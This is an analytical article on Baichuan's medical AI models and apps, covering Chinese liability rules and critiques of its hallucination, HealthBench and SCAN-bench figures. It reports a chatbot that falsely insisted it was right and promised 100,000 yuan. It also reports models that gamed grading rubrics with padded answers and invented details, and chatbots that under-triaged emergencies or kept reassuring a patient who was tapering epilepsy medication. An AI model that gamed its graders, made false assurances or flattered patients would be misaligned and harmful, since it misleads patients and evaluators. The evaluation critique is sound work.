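- the setting in which people use the AI, and how autonomous and transparent it is;
- its potential risks and how many people they could affect;
- what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

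The Civil Code's product liability rules are an express exception to Article 3, so a court still has to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The opinions cover AI products in a separate article, which Sun reads as applying to AI in physical form, such as self-driving cars. Under that article, courts judge defects by the product's nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user has. Sun thinks generative AI falls under fault liability in principle. Medical use raises the provider's duty of care but does not change the rule.

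An earlier case supports the same conclusion. In June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and its answer described a campus inaccurately. When he objected, the chatbot replied that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions page, it replied that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to 浙江法治报 (2026). The court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding promise for itself or for its provider.

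The court also treated the chatbot as a service. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the judges reasoned that generative AI lacks the standardised, stable and inspectable quality measures of a product. They applied fault liability and ruled against Liang.

*人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, a 2024 law article, argues that a product need not be tangible and that AI output can itself be a product. It also recommends presuming causation in some cases and distinguishing AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one.

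Fault liability is now more likely for Baixiaoyi, but Sun's reasoning fits medicine badly. He separates generative AI from physical products partly because it outputs information and does not directly injure anyone. But wrong information about a drug dose will quite predictably injure people who follow it. Under his distinction, the two-screen machine Baichuan sells to hospitals looks like a product because it is a physical object. Oddly, an app running the same model would face the more lenient rule, even though it has no doctor to catch its errors.

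Article 7, on generative AI providers, gives patients little protection. It makes a provider liable if content infringes someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights and the provider fails to act after receiving notice. Notifying the company can help stop a false accusation from being generated again, but it doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong medicine, though it could protect later users. 人民法院报 (2026), the courts' newspaper, reports that the court's adjudication committee would not rule out liability without notice where a provider ignores an obvious infringement. If several users reported the same dangerous answer and Baichuan didn't correct it, the company would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

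### "For reference only"

In August 2026 a man surnamed Chen noticed that the tip of his tongue was red, burning and slightly sore. He typed his symptoms into the "AI find medicine" feature of a shopping platform unconnected to Baichuan. Within seconds it gave him a treatment plan that included a mouth spray, with a link to buy it. The spray caused sharp pain for several minutes and made him drool and spit it out. He then found that it contained alcohol and was unsuitable for broken tissue in the mouth.

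上观新闻's *AI问诊荐药再到一键下单* (2026) describes a man who found no way to complain through a platform's AI feature. The online agent he reached mainly handled takeaway orders. After he telephoned, the platform gave him a 200-yuan voucher and they settled, so no court ruled on the case.

The page Chen used had small print at the top labeling the content as AI-generated and for reference only. Cui Lili, who studies the digital economy at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told 上观新闻 that this wording does not always exempt a platform from liability. In her view, it also matters whether the platform actually informed the user of the risks. Shen Qi of Fudan University objects to the speed of one-tap ordering. People normally learn how far to trust an AI by questioning it and checking its answers, but with one tap they may buy the medicine before they can judge.

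A warning can help a company defend a product liability claim in Chinese courts. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe a 2023 ruling in Jiangsu on a car's automatic braking system. The manual clearly told buyers that the system could not detect certain objects in some situations, and the court held that the system was not defective. That warning was useful because it described a particular failure. A person with a sore tongue would have no reason to avoid this spray after reading "for reference only", but would after reading "contains alcohol, do not use on broken skin in the mouth". The AI could also have asked whether the skin was broken.

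### Baichuan's exposure

Baixiaoyi's "for reference" disclaimer doesn't specify who is liable if an answer is wrong. JD Health has publicly gone further, telling 杨 that the platform will bear responsibility under its user agreement if its AI makes an obvious error in a basic consultation. The promise is limited because the agreement sets the terms, but JD Health does accept that the company, rather than the user, is responsible for some errors.

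Baichuan would have a better defence than the shopping platform on the facts of the gout case, because M4 sent the user to a hospital. The control layer meant to block unsafe actions would also help its defence under Article 3, if Baichuan could show that the layer worked in that conversation.

Baichuan's marketing could hurt its case, though. In its opinions, the court directs judges to distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones when they divide responsibility, and Baichuan promotes M4 as a medical model that tries to rule out emergencies first. If M4 told a user with a tight chest to rest and wait until morning, the user's lawyer could quote the company's announcement as evidence that a safer answer was technically possible.

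## Doctors' safety objections and Baichuan's replies

In January 2026 one of China's best-known physicians warned that doctors who train with AI may never learn to recognise its bad advice. Hospitals need doctors who can, because they are responsible when a doctor follows that advice.

### Whether young doctors will learn to judge the AI

Zhang Wenhong heads the infectious diseases department at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai and became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. At a forum in Hong Kong on 10 January, he said he refused to introduce AI into hospital medical record systems. Wei (2026), in *Medical expert's concern about AI sparks discussion*, reports that Zhang uses AI himself and is confident he can spot its mistakes. He worries that doctors who are still training may never develop the judgement to question the AI's output if it becomes the standard answer.

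Wang replied within two weeks. According to *Renowned Chinese Doctor's Refusal to Integrate AI Into Medical Record System* (Liu, 2026), he thinks the remedy is to change how doctors use AI. In his view, it should remind them of what they may have missed and check their conclusions, and they would learn from the feedback. He also objected that "the growth of doctors cannot come at the expense of current patients."

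Wang has a point about patients. Wei describes a hospital in Ningbo where an AI tool called PANDA has analyzed more than 180,000 CT scans and flagged over 20 cancer cases that initially went unnoticed. That is roughly one case per 9,000 scans, and the hospital's figures leave out false alarms. But those patients would have lost a great deal if their doctors had worked without AI to practice their skills.

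The two men disagree less than the exchange suggests, because a trainee could make a diagnosis before consulting the AI. In the first version of Baichuan's paediatric system, however, the AI questions the family and gives the doctor a diagnosis before the doctor has formed one, which is very much what Zhang fears. The second version prompts the doctor during the conversation. To follow Wang's advice, the system would have to stay silent until the doctor had entered a diagnosis. In Wei and Liu's account, neither man cited a study of how trainees fare with or without AI.

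Doctors will use AI even if it is kept out of the records. *AI“无照行医”，责任不能“无人认领”* (2026), a commentary by Luo Yidan in the newspaper 新京报, cites a survey of 528 doctors in which 98.5% had used AI in the previous three months and 81.4% had used Doubao. This helps Baichuan's case, since M4 is supposed to link each medical conclusion to a specific passage that a trainee can read and dispute. *Baichuan-M4* (2026), the model's technical report by Baichuan AI and Tsinghua University, reports that M4 scores 90.0 for citation precision on Baichuan's own set of 657 questions, while the other models score between 43.8 and 55.9. Trainees could learn from those links if they read them carefully, but when hurried they might trust an answer just because it has a link.

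Baichuan's safety case also depends on the skill that Zhang wants to protect, because it assumes that doctors can tell when M4 is wrong. The technical report describes M4 as an assistive tool whose output must not replace a licensed physician's independent judgement or be used directly for final diagnosis, treatment planning, prescriptions or emergency decisions.

Wang's public statements are bolder. He told reporters that optimised models have matched doctors, and may surpass them, in diagnostic thoroughness and in avoiding hallucinations. His plan with Ni for a million AI paediatricians goes further still. Gao Wen, who directs technology transfer at Capital Medical University, told Wei that he doesn't expect AI to replace doctors in the short term. Wang's answer to Zhang, that AI only reminds and checks, is easier to defend, but it describes a more modest product than the one he plans.

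### How Baichuan counts false statements

Baichuan's claim about hallucinations rests on a test that it built itself and described in the Baichuan-M3 Team's *Baichuan-M3* (2026). The model answers health questions without any search tools. GPT-5 splits each answer into single factual claims, and a checking program searches clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources for evidence on each one. The program labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. A refuted claim counts in full and an uncertain one counts half:

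*hallucination rate = (refuted claims + ½ × uncertain claims) ÷ all claims*

For M3, 2.45% of claims were refuted and 2.07% were uncertain, which gives the 3.5% that Baichuan advertised. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-High, the shares were 2.37% and 2.78%, which gives just under 3.8%. Counting uncertain claims is reasonable in medicine, but it gave M3 the "lowest hallucination rate" even though a slightly larger share of M3's claims was refuted.

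A low error rate can also leave a false claim in a typical answer. In the M3 team's trials, Baichuan's own extraction model found about 47 claims, apparently per answer. If 2.45% of claims are false, an answer of that length contains about one false claim on average.

The formula treats every claim alike, so a wrong dose counts as much as a wrong date for a clinical trial. A model can also lower its rate by adding true but trivial statements. The M3 team corrected for this in training by grouping similar claims and giving central ones more weight, but the published rate still divides by the plain number of claims.

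The comparison with rival models may also favour M3, because Baichuan used a faster version of the same checker to reward M3 during training. The refuted share fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, while M3's score on HealthBench, a general test of medical answers, fell by about one point. The improvement seems real, since the checker consults outside sources and M3 could not earn the reward just by sounding confident. But GPT-5.2 was not trained against this kind of checker, so some of M3's lead may come from learning what the checker accepts. Doctors could test this by checking a sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

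The later figures are harder to interpret.

| Model | Reported rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| M3 (January 2026) | 3.5% | No search tools |
| M3 Plus (January 2026) | 2.6% | M3 with retrieval of medical evidence |
| M4 (June 2026) | 3.3% | Baichuan has not specified whether M4 could search |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | Same basis as M4, according to Baichuan |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.9% | Same basis as M4, according to Baichuan |
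| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.8% | Same basis as M4, according to Baichuan |

GMT8 Press' *After 9 days! Banchuan Intelligence has released a new model M3 Plus* (2026) presents the change from 3.5% to 2.6% as a drop on the same evaluation. But TMTPost reported that M3 Plus combined the M3 base model with Baichuan's evidence technology, so the drop probably reflects the benefit of looking things up.

M4's hallucination rate was 3.3% and M3 Plus's was 2.6%, but the two models may have worked under different conditions, so these figures don't establish that M4 hallucinates more. If M4 had no search tools and the test was otherwise unchanged, it improved on M3 by only 0.2 percentage points in five months. If it could search, it did worse than M3 Plus. A hospital should ask Baichuan for the rate in the configuration it is going to install.

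Even a perfect hallucination rate would not count what the model fails to mention. Jiang, Chen and colleagues sorted the errors of ten models on MedBench, a Chinese medical test, in *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*. Omissions made up 39.7% of the errors in open-ended answers and hallucinations 16.1%. In complex medical reasoning, omissions made up 96.3%. The answers date from 2024 and none came from a Baichuan model, so the proportions may not hold for M4, but its hallucination rate would still not count omissions. If M4 explained chest pain accurately but didn't tell the user to call an ambulance, its hallucination rate for that answer would be zero.

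### HealthBench and SCAN-bench

HealthBench does penalise omissions. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI created it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that a good reply should meet, such as asking about a missing symptom or sending the person to emergency care. A language model checks the reply against the criteria, which add or subtract points, and the score is the share of available points earned.

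M4 scored 68.6, according to the announcement that 杨 relays. Baichuan put it more than 10 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the runner-up, and 15.9 points ahead on the Hard subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. The overall lead is a little odd because it puts GPT-5.5 below 58.6, although Baichuan's M3 report gave the older GPT-5.2-High 63.3. OpenAI's model may have got worse at this test, or Baichuan may have run the two with different settings. M4's lead over M3, which scored 65.1, is smaller, at 3.5 points.

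Baichuan's "number one in the world" ranking is also six months old. The June 2026 announcement compares M4 with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not with any model released since.

A model can earn most of the points in a conversation and still miss the one that mattered, so an average of 68.6 doesn't mean that 68.6% of patients would receive safe advice. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, notes that leading models' worst-case scores on HealthBench fell by a third and that their behaviour in emergencies remained unreliable. Those were 2025 models, but Baichuan has not published a worst-case score that would show whether M4 has the same weakness.

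Baichuan also trains its models on criteria much like HealthBench's. The M3 team found that an earlier version of this training taught models to try to score points with long-winded answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details. The team then added new criteria whenever it found a model exploiting the old ones, and medical experts approved each addition. This remedy is sensible, but the need for it is a good reason to want evidence from outside this kind of test.

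SCAN-bench is Baichuan's attempt to test a whole consultation. It draws on the OSCE, an exam in which medical students move between stations and examine people acting as patients. Baichuan says more than 150 practising doctors helped build SCAN-bench. The version in the M3 report has 303 cases. The model questions a simulated patient, chooses tests from 38 categories, then gives a diagnosis. Each case has a checklist of about 29 items, and GPT-4.1 counts how many the model's questions covered. M4 scored 79.0 on first visits and 74.7 on follow-ups.

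M3 also beat human doctors on SCAN-bench. The doctors came from top-tier hospitals and had at least five years' experience, but they scored 40.1 for spotting danger signs, compared with 75.8 for M3. Some of this gap comes from the checklist, which gives points for asking about every item on it. An experienced doctor may reach the right answer in six questions, and one seeing 60 patients in a morning has no time to ask more. But the checklist doesn't explain all of M3's lead, because M3 also scored higher on the final diagnosis, which isn't scored on the number of questions asked.

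The test's coverage is a bigger problem for the hospital product. The 303 cases in the M3 report come from 12 departments, none of which is paediatrics. They include 111 cases from general practice, 14 from cardiology and two from geriatrics. A high score on these adult specialties is weak evidence of how well the model would assess a feverish two-year-old whose parents describe the symptoms.

Simulated patients are probably easier to question than real ones, too. When Baichuan trained M3, it gave the simulated patients passive personalities because more forthcoming ones made the consultations hard to reproduce. In a quarter of the sessions, it inserted a scripted interruption by the patient. A real patient may insist that the pain is nothing, or answer a question the AI didn't ask.

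Finally, a model can rank first in a comparison and still often be wrong, so a press release that reports only the ranking can be truthful yet omit the accuracy that patients care about. In the M4 report's test on 4,893 images of skin conditions, M4 beat every other model listed. Its top suggestion was exactly right in 30.8% of cases, and its six best suggestions included the right disease category in 60.7%. M4 should do better in a real consultation, because the test gave it only an image, without the patient's history.

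### Agreement with the experts in Beijing

The main figure for the AI paediatrician itself is a claimed 95% agreement with experts at Beijing Children's Hospital. This is more relevant to a hospital than a HealthBench score, but it is unclear how many cases the comparison covered or who selected them. Case selection matters because if 90 of 100 children have ordinary colds, a system that always suggests a cold will agree with the experts 90% of the time.

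If the experts saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, some of the agreement may come from the AI's influence on them. The system also learned from the hospital's records and specialists, so high agreement with those specialists' colleagues would partly show that it had picked up the hospital's habits. Those habits may not suit Weinan, where doctors see different children and have fewer tests available.

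It is also unclear what happened in the other 5%. If the same rate held for the Weinan clinic's 5,732 patients, the AI and the experts would have disagreed on about 287 of them. Most of those disagreements could be over what to call the same mild infection, but a single missed case of meningitis would matter more than all of those. Baichuan and the hospital could answer this by publishing the disagreements, sorted by how much harm the patient would have suffered if the doctor had followed the AI.

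### Patients who trust the chatbot

Luo's commentary in 新京报 describes a patient who trusted AI too much and a man who distrusted a doctor for apparently using it. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle with epilepsy, relied on ChatGPT for a schedule to reduce her medication. According to her parents' lawsuit against OpenAI, she expressed worry about it 158 times and kept getting replies that she should continue. She died of sudden death in epilepsy, with a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level of the drug in her blood. In Xuzhou, a man refused a prescription for a relative because the doctor appeared to have checked the drug with the chatbot Doubao. The hospital said the doctor was only verifying the drug, found it unsuitable and did not prescribe it that day.

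Luo thinks patients treat an AI's answer as authoritative when they look it up themselves but consider a doctor careless for doing the same. When the AI's answer differs from the doctor's, the doctor has to defend the decision against software that wasn't used in the visit.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), a *Nature Medicine* study by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested a chatbot's advice on whether to seek care. The chatbot was ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each one under 16 different conditions, producing 960 answers. Three physicians independently rated each case's urgency on a four-step scale from non-urgent to emergency.

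ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reports that the tool told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, when they needed to go to an emergency department immediately. It also overestimated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency.

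epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But when the case description played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice rose almost twelvefold. This could be dangerous because people often play down their symptoms, particularly if they would rather not go to hospital.

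OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. This is partly fair, because people can add details over several messages, and follow-up questions might have revealed how ill some of these patients were. The 960 answers also come from only 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could have a large effect on the 52% figure. But a patient who is struggling to breathe may send one message and act on the reply.

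Wang responds to the problem of trust by arguing that general chatbots cause this kind of conflict and that AI tied into the health system would not. This is plausible for the AI paediatrician, because the doctor is in the room and can explain or reject its suggestion. It is much less convincing for Baixiaoyi, whose users are often at home. If the app wrongly told someone with ketoacidosis to wait before seeing a doctor, its connection to a hospital would not help them during the wait.

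M4's practice of asking more questions and checking for emergencies first is a better reply because it addresses the error directly. Its training also rewards short consultations only when their medical quality is high enough. However, the technical report lists triage before a visit and the detection of danger signs among M4's uses, while warning against relying directly on its output for emergency decisions. This is a problem for the app, because wrongly telling a user at home that a symptom can wait is an emergency decision.

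Other evidence favours AI doctors. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. It also reached the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively than the physicians.

These results are compatible with the failures of ChatGPT Health because the studies tested different tasks. Microsoft measured whether a system could name the disease in a published case, using records that include test results a patient at home would not have. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured whether a system could tell from a description how soon a patient needed help. An AI could be excellent at diagnosing published cases and still be dangerous at judging urgency, which is the task Baixiaoyi's users mostly depend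 on.

Neither study tested a Baichuan product. Repeating the *Nature Medicine* test on Baixiaoyi would take only 960 conversations, and M4 could ask any number of questions. The most useful cases would be ones where the patient insists that the problem is probably nothing serious.
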